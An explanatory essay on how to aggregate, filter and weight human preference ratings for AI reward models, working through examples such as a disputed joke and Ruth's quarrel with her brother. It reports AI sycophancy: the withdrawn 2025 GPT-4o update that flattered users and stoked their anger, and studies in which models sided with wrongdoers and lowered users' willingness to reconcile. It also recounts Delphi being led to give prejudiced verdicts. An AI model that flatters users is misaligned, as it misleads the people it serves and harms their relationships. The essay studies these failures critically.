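Keeping only unanimous items did worst, but it left only about 15% of the items, so the models had much less to learn from. Keeping every rating had an advantage because it gave the models about three times as many examples as majority voting. Averaging and majority voting can be compared more fairly, since both produce one label per item. Averaging did much better than majority voting, which was hardly better than using one person's rating.

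These results suggest that the ratings a majority vote discards contain useful information. But the researchers measured only whether answers became less toxic, and a chatbot can avoid toxicity by giving bland answers, so the results do not show that the resulting models judged better.

Keeping every label doesn't stop the chatbot from learning to tell the joke either, because it only reduces the joke's lead in the reward model from 4.7 to 1.4. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that account for diversity but then select a single best answer.

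A reward model can instead predict how much people will disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each answer an average score and a spread around it. It predicted individual preferences as well as an ordinary reward model, with an accuracy of about 66% on one dataset. Given one disputed pair and one that people agreed on, it identified the disputed one about 62% of the time, while the ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing. The model will still miss many disputes. To train such models well, developers need more ratings per item than they usually collect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides a dataset in which at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts.

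The developer could then subtract part of the spread from each score. Suppose the joke has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1.5, while the blander answer has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3. Subtracting half the spread lowers the joke to 0.25 and the blander answer to 0.45, so the chatbot learns to avoid the joke. The same rule would penalise a friendly answer about a gay couple's wedding if a fifth of annotators disliked it, because the spread measures how much people disagree and not whether their objections are sound.

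### Weighting strong objections

Weighting by strength helps a minority that cares more than the majority does. If the objectors call the blander answer much better (3) and everyone else calls the joke slightly better (1), the objectors' total weight is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 for the rest. The joke's lead falls from 1.4 to 0.3. With these weights, the objectors would win if they made up more than a quarter of the annotators.

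In NVIDIA's procedure, though, the weighting comes too late to help them. Suppose four annotators slightly prefer the joke and one finds the blander answer much better. The researchers keep the three closest ratings, which all slightly favour the joke, and discard the strong objection before applying any weights. They could avoid this by weighting the individual ratings first. But people can also feel strongly because of prejudice, so this would give more influence to an annotator disgusted by the wedding as well as to one hurt by the joke.

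### Modelling groups separately

A developer who wants to know how a particular group would judge an answer can model its members separately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer then chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men, or a jury with several Black members for a post about race. The program repeatedly fills the seats with annotators who fit, predicts their votes and averages them for each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages.

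If seats follow the make-up of the whole pool, a jury of twelve will usually include two or three people who object to the joke, and the joke will pass. The jury will reject it if the developer gives seven seats to objectors. The developer therefore still has to decide whose views should count, but has to do so openly, and other people can criticise the decision. With an ordinary majority vote, the recruitment of annotators determines whose views count, often without anyone having thought about it.

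There is a good case for giving more jury seats to the people a joke is about, since they know more about how such jokes affect them. However, a developer usually knows annotators' sex, age or race but not their experience, and Ali and colleagues' figures show how much members of one group can differ. Jury learning handles this better than a separate model for each group would, because it predicts individual votes. But the jurors are still only predictions, and a model with few ratings from a small group will probably predict that group's members badly.

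*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to learn more from a small group's ratings. The method starts with a general reward model and keeps only the group's preferences that contradict it, on the grounds that the others add little. This is the reverse of an agreement filter and has the opposite weakness, because it keeps mistakes that contradict the model. Suppose the group really differs from the general model on 10% of pairs, and its members choose the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time. Their ratings will contradict the model on 9% of pairs because of real differences and on another 9% because of mistakes. Half of the preferences kept will therefore be mistakes, so the developer should check that people make the same choices again before training on them.

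Even a repeated preference may be a prejudice, and the developer can tell whether it is only by looking at the reasons for it. NVIDIA already asks its annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Training a reward model on the justifications in the 2024 dataset worked less well than training on the ratings, but people could still read them. The limit on spread removed only about a thousand pairs from that dataset. A few reviewers could have read the dissenters' reasons in days and put back the pairs where someone noticed an insult that the others missed.

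## Filtering human feedback by personal stake, mood and reflection

A developer can filter ratings by strength or agreement using only the ratings. Rawls's other conditions concern the rater: whether she stands to gain, is calm, knows the facts, and has thought about them. The developer needs some record of who the rater was and how she worked to apply these conditions.

Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her brother because she refused to let him stay in her flat after he lost his job. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong, and it offers two answers. In answer A, it tells her that she was right to protect her home. In answer B, it suggests that she apologise and let him stay for a month. Ruth prefers A.

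### Rating advice about one's own quarrel

When Ruth chooses between the answers, she is also deciding who was right in her own quarrel. Her rating passes Rawls's condition on the narrow reading, because preferring A wins her nothing from her brother. It fails on the broad reading, because A spares her from apologizing and lets her think well of herself. The broad reading seems more useful here, because users often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they can find out whether the advice was good. Their ratings are therefore likely to depend heavily on how the answer makes them feel.

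Ruth also knows that her brother stole money from her the last time he stayed. A paid annotator would not know this, because she did not mention it to the chatbot. Her preference for A may come from vanity, this knowledge or both, and a developer who sees only the rating cannot tell which.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. Excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model is usually called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

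OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer leads by 1 point (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If it makes up 50%, the flattering answer leads by half a point. The lead switches at 40%, even with no change in anyone's judgment of either answer.

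OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. The episode is therefore good evidence that users' ratings can contribute to flattery, but it does not show how much they contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the thumbs data because it relied on the same kind of judgment. If people enjoy flattery when they rate single answers, they will probably also enjoy it when they try a whole model.

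A condition on personal stake would have favoured the testers, who had no part in the users' quarrels. But a condition on confidence would have excluded them, because they had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' reactions look good. It still finds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, particularly a thumbs-down, which usually means something went wrong. This suggests treating the two ratings differently. If Ruth gives an answer a thumbs-down because the chatbot confused her brother with her husband, her stake in the quarrel is no reason to doubt her.

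### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one such case, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

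The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each of these participants a chatbot that flattered or one that did not. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery on seven-point scales.

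| | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Flattery made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, yet they rated the flattering replies as better. A friendlier tone made no clear difference to how people judged the dispute. Telling them that a human had written the reply also made no clear difference to their judgments, although they trusted the writer more.

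Filtering feedback by personal stake may remove less of this bias than expected. The preference for flattery was weakest among people discussing their own conflicts, though it should have been strongest there if a real stake were its main cause. The comparison is rough because those people had a long conversation instead of reading one reply. The other participants also imagined being someone involved when they rated the replies, so the experiments do not show how a detached outsider would rate them. Still, a developer who replaces users with annotators and asks them to imagine being the user may keep much of the bias.

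Annotators also seem to reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human feedback data and found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

Asking users whether an answer was fair would probably not help either. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views.

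The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences may come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants' added confidence may have been justified, as Ruth's perhaps is. A better reason to distrust the flattering replies is that they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which a developer can check without deciding who was right.

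### Pay, speed and fatigue

Paid annotators have no part in the user's quarrel, but they often have a stake in finishing quickly. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, explains that developers commonly pay a flat rate per item, which gives every annotator a reason to hurry and leaves slow, careful ones earning very little per hour. The review cites evidence that strict time limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks make ratings more variable. It recommends hourly pay based on how long the work actually takes.

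Annotators' speeds vary enough that a flat rate per item can lead to very different hourly pay. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one annotator to 418 seconds for another. At $1 per pair, the faster annotator would earn about $33 an hour and the slower about $8.60.

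It is less clear that fast ratings are worse. The researchers in that study kept one very fast annotator, who read professionally and worked at a steady pace. Removing this person's ratings changed the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that the study's conclusions don't depend on that annotator, but one person among several has limited influence on an average, so it is weak evidence about whether fast and slow ratings differ in general. Deleting all ratings below some time limit would have excluded someone with relevant expertise.

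Changes in how one person works over time may be a better sign of carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators labelling the sentiment of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The increase was clearest for two of the annotators, and agreement fell fastest in the same batches. The annotators may have started labelling without much thought. But the study followed only three people, and runs also get longer when a batch contains more texts with the same sentiment.

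Developers can check for inattention by inserting questions with known answers, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data generally have no correct answers. A test question can catch an annotator who prefers gibberish to a clear explanation, but a question about Ruth's quarrel would mostly check whether the annotator agrees with the developer.

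Ghafouri and colleagues say that time pressure encourages snap judgments, and that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Answers change considerably when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Offering annotators that option seems better than using their speed to guess who had no opinion. An annotator who had time to think might still overlook the brother's side. The experiments on reflection suggest that showing her an argument for his side would help more than making her wait.

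### Strain that annotators share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more concerned about moods that the work itself produces in many annotators at once than about one annotator's bad night. The same workers may label violent or abusive material in the morning and compare chatbot answers in the afternoon. The researchers suggest that the strain of the first task could lead workers to prefer intensely reassuring answers in the second.

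In their model, the share of people who prefer an answer is an average over annotators' states. Suppose calm annotators prefer a measured answer to an intensely reassuring one 60% of the time, and strained annotators do so 40% of the time. If 30% of the ratings come from strained annotators, the measured answer wins 54% of comparisons (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%). If 60% come from strained annotators, it wins only 48%, and the reward model will learn to favour the reassuring answer. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions will only make the estimate of 48% more precise.

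Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. By the usual formula, *n* ratings with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so 100 ratings with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine. Filtering for agreement will not catch a shift that annotators share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that this is a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Outside researchers can seldom look for the effect because the available datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and what annotators had seen earlier.

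*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators partly by their mood and fatigue. This could reduce careless mistakes, but it could also steer insulting jokes away from the annotators who find them upsetting and may be best able to explain why. A developer could instead give everyone regular breaks, which improves the ratings without excluding anyone.

### Asking for better judgments

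Better working conditions change how people judge but don't filter their judgments. Some researchers go further and change the question people are asked. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose the principle that an AI assistant should follow when helping a group in a harvesting game. Some participants knew their position in the group, while others chose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing theirs. Across five studies with 2,508 people, those behind the veil more often chose an assistant that gave priority to the worst-off.

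Participants later learned how the choice affected them. Weidinger and colleagues report that those who had chosen behind the veil were still more likely than the others to endorse priority for the worst-off, even when they had a selfish reason to change their minds. These participants' explanations suggested that they had thought more about fairness. Political views and attitudes to risk did not account for the difference.

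In the experiments by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, by contrast, a veil led people to favour the greatest total benefit. The two sets of experiments used different choices, so their results do not contradict each other. But a developer who adopts a veil still has to decide how to describe the options and whose positions people might occupy. The DeepMind researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that they had studied only one very specific use of AI and would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures.

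A veil could also help with Ruth's quarrel. Ruth cannot forget which sibling she is, but an annotator could compare the answers as though they might turn out to be either sibling, which would give them a reason to notice if an answer ignored the brother. The annotator still would not know about the theft, so the veil corrects for partiality but does not supply missing facts.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting values instead of ratings. Participants describe what they think matters in a situation, and each value is written on a "values card". They then say which of two values is wiser in that situation. These comparisons form a moral graph, in which each link records a context, a value and a second value that people consider wiser. In a family quarrel, one card might describe making a person feel supported, and another helping her understand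 what she and her brother each need. If participants call the second wiser, that is a reason for the chatbot to do more than flatter her, even though users enjoy flattery.

Unlike a thumbs-up, this method separates what people like from what they endorse on reflection. It offers less protection against a shared prejudice. In a society that believes sisters should always obey their brothers, many people would call obedience the wiser value. The graph would at least record that belief, so an outsider could see and challenge it.

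### Delphi as a test of crowdsourced judgments

Researchers trained Delphi, an AI model, to predict people's moral judgments of everyday situations and released a public version in 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it received more than four million queries. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), says that Rawls's 1951 paper foreshadowed the approach. The researchers hoped that a neural network could learn the patterns behind many people's moral judgments from examples.

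Jiang and colleagues did not adopt Rawls's screening. Their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined four existing datasets of judgments, mostly by educated white people in the United States doing paid online tasks. The researchers had no access to the annotators, so they could not check who had been calm or well informed. The judgments probably met some of Rawls's tests anyway, because the situations were mostly simple and familiar, such as talking loudly in a library, and the annotators generally had nothing to gain from their answers. But nobody gave the people concerned a hearing, or checked whether competent judges in other places agreed.

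The Norm Bank also has far fewer separate judgments than its 1.7 million entries, because the researchers produced many entries by negating a statement, turning it into a question or adding context from the same source. As with Knight's ten weak judgments, several entries may repeat a single opinion. The data also mix moral judgments with other kinds. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that drinking soy milk when allergic to it is bad for medical reasons, not moral ones. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral and social norms have no clear boundary. This is a fair reply for judgments about rudeness, but it does not answer the allergy example well.

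Delphi matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank. The researchers tested it for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social identities into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them, or about 105. The rate was about 6% for identities defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and about 3% for people from regions such as Africa and the Middle East. It was zero for identities defined by gender and sexual orientation.

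Some of these failures may describe the world as it is, since poor people are often denied rights in practice. When the researchers added the word "should", Delphi rejected only 0.2% of the statements. It also denied some rights to wealthy and beautiful people, which looks more like a response to unusual phrasing than prejudice. But agreeing that every group has human rights is an easy test. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how early visitors to the website easily got Delphi to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and even some in favour of genocide. Delphi also misjudged some customs, labelling eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

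Delphi is an imperfect test of Rawls's conditions, because a model can make mistakes that none of its annotators made. But it suggests that people can pass prejudice on to a model even when they judge simple cases in which they have no stake.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding judgments rather than removing any. They took 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race, gender and other identities, and asked at least three annotators to correct Delphi's answer to each. The retrained model disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements about rights, down from 1.3%. The new data covered the same subjects as the test, so the model may have improved less on other subjects.

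They also built a version that combined Delphi's predictions with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill". A program checked for contradictions between the rules and the predictions and discarded the predictions that fitted worst. For example, Delphi rated achieving a greater good as acceptable, but the combined system rated mass genocide as an unacceptable way to achieve one. This version was 3.7% more accurate on morally charged trick questions and 2% less accurate on ordinary ones. It is closer to reflective equilibrium than the original, although the rules stayed fixed.

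*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares reflective equilibrium to repeated rounds in which developers generate answers, criticise them and retrain the model. In this comparison, red teaming (deliberately attacking the model) corresponds to testing principles against difficult cases. The comparison is partly apt, but developers usually adjust only the model to fit the ratings, whereas reflective equilibrium allows revision of both principles and judgments.

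*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms that make a language model's judgments more coherent, and links this to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is encouraging for questions with known answers, but a prejudice can also be coherent, and there may be no known answer to check it against.

### Deleting a rating or tagging it

A developer can apply Rawls's conditions by deleting ratings that fail any of them, or by tagging those ratings with labels such as "own case" or "very fast" and changing their weight based on the tag.

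Suppose three paid annotators also choose between the answers to Ruth. Two prefer B, one of them after only eight seconds, and the third prefers A. The table shows the results under each design, using invented weights. The last column gives the lead that a reward model would learn if many similar items had the same balance of ratings.

| Treatment | Weight for A | Weight for B | Lead in the reward model |
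|---|---|---|---|
| Count all four ratings equally | 2 | 2 | none |
| Delete Ruth's rating | 1 | 2 | B by 0.69 |
| Delete Ruth's rating and the very fast one | 1 | 1 | none |
| Count Ruth's rating as 0.4 | 1.4 | 2 | B by 0.36 |
| Count Ruth's as 0.4 and the very fast one as 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | B by 0.07 |

Adding one more condition turns a clear win for B into a tie if the developer deletes ratings. If she tags them instead, B's lead still shrinks, but she can see why and try other weights. She can also return to a tagged rating when she learns something new. Suppose the "own case" tag prompts a message asking Ruth why she preferred A, and she mentions the theft. The annotators compare the answers again with this fact included, and two of the three now prefer A. With Ruth's rating still weighted at 0.4, A leads by 2.4 to 1. If the developer had deleted Ruth's rating automatically, nobody would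 have asked for her reasons.

Tags also let the weight depend on the question. Ruth's rating could count fully on whether the chatbot understood her situation and less on whether she owes her brother an apology. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend something similar for inconsistent answers. They would exclude or discount an answer if the annotator seems to have no real view, fix the question if its wording caused the inconsistency, and train normally on answers that stay the same across wordings and over time.

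The main weakness of tagging is that someone has to choose the weights. A company that profits when users come back has a reason to discount their ratings too little. Users can also outweigh annotators because there are so many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at 500 million, far more people than any company could employ as annotators. Suppose 2,000 users rate advice about their own quarrels and 30 annotators rate similar advice. If each user's rating counts 0.4 times as much as an annotator's, the users still outweigh the annotators by 800 to 30. To limit the users to a quarter of the total weight, the developer would have to count each of their ratings as 0.005. It is simpler to set each group's total influence first.

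Deletion still makes sense for ratings that contain no judgment, such as those from an automated program or from someone who always picks the answer on the left. It is also safer when keeping the record would endanger the rater's privacy. A tag marking someone as distressed during a family quarrel is sensitive information, and a developer should not collect it merely because it might improve a reward model.

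### What an audit would measure

To find out whether a condition helps, a developer would have to compare ratings that differ in that condition and little else.

| Condition | What to record | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| No personal stake | Whether the rater is a party to the dispute | Ratings by the user and by outsiders who know the same facts |
| Calm | Breaks, hours worked and distressing material seen | The same person's ratings of repeated items early and late in a shift |
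| Care | Time per item and method of payment | Ratings by annotators randomly assigned to hourly or flat-rate pay |
| Information | Which facts the rater had | Ratings before and after the rater learns a missing fact |

Random assignment matters because annotators who choose to work slowly may differ from the others in many ways. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know whether reflection helps should randomly choose which annotators first read an argument for the answer they like less.

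The audit should also examine the ratings a filter removes. A panel could review a random sample of removed and kept ratings, without knowing which were which, and estimate how many sound judgments the filter excluded and how many poor ones it admitted. The panel should include people the advice concerns, because it may otherwise share the annotators' biases. The developer should also check whether the filter removes some groups' ratings more often than others'.

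Finally, she could train one reward model with the filter and one without, and test both on quarrels told from each side. Nobody needs to know who was right, because if a model gives its highest score to "you were right" both when Ruth tells the story and when her brother does, it has learned to reward flattery.

### When AI models supply the ratings

Developers increasingly use AI models to rate or revise answers. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model criticises its own answer against a list of written principles and then rewrites it. The original and revised answers can later be used as training data without new human ratings. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train models to reason about whatever principles they are given, also without human annotation. On principles not used in training, their answers won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons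 with answers from models that had only been given the principles as instructions.

An AI rater has no relatives to favor, does not get tired and earns no more for hurrying, so it seems to meet several of Rawls's conditions automatically. But if the people who trained it rewarded flattery, its ratings may share their bias. Many of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the user's side in quarrels where the models had no stake. Agreement among 10,000 ratings from one model is also weak evidence, because they are closer to one person's opinion repeated 10,000 times than to a survey.

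AI raters are easier to test than people because a developer can give a model Ruth's version of the quarrel and her brother's in separate conversations, so the first doesn't affect how it rates the second. The developer can repeat this for thousands of quarrels and measure how often the verdict depends on who tells the story. The developer should also check whether the model gives higher ratings to answers that it or a closely related model wrote, since this would be the closest equivalent to a person judging their own case.

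Ratings based on written principles also fail Rawls's 1951 test that judgments be intuitive. If a model rates answer B higher because its instructions favour reconciliation, its rating is not evidence that favouring reconciliation is right. To test the instructions, the developer still needs judgments from people who have not seen them, including some who have refused to take in a relative and some whose relatives turned them away.
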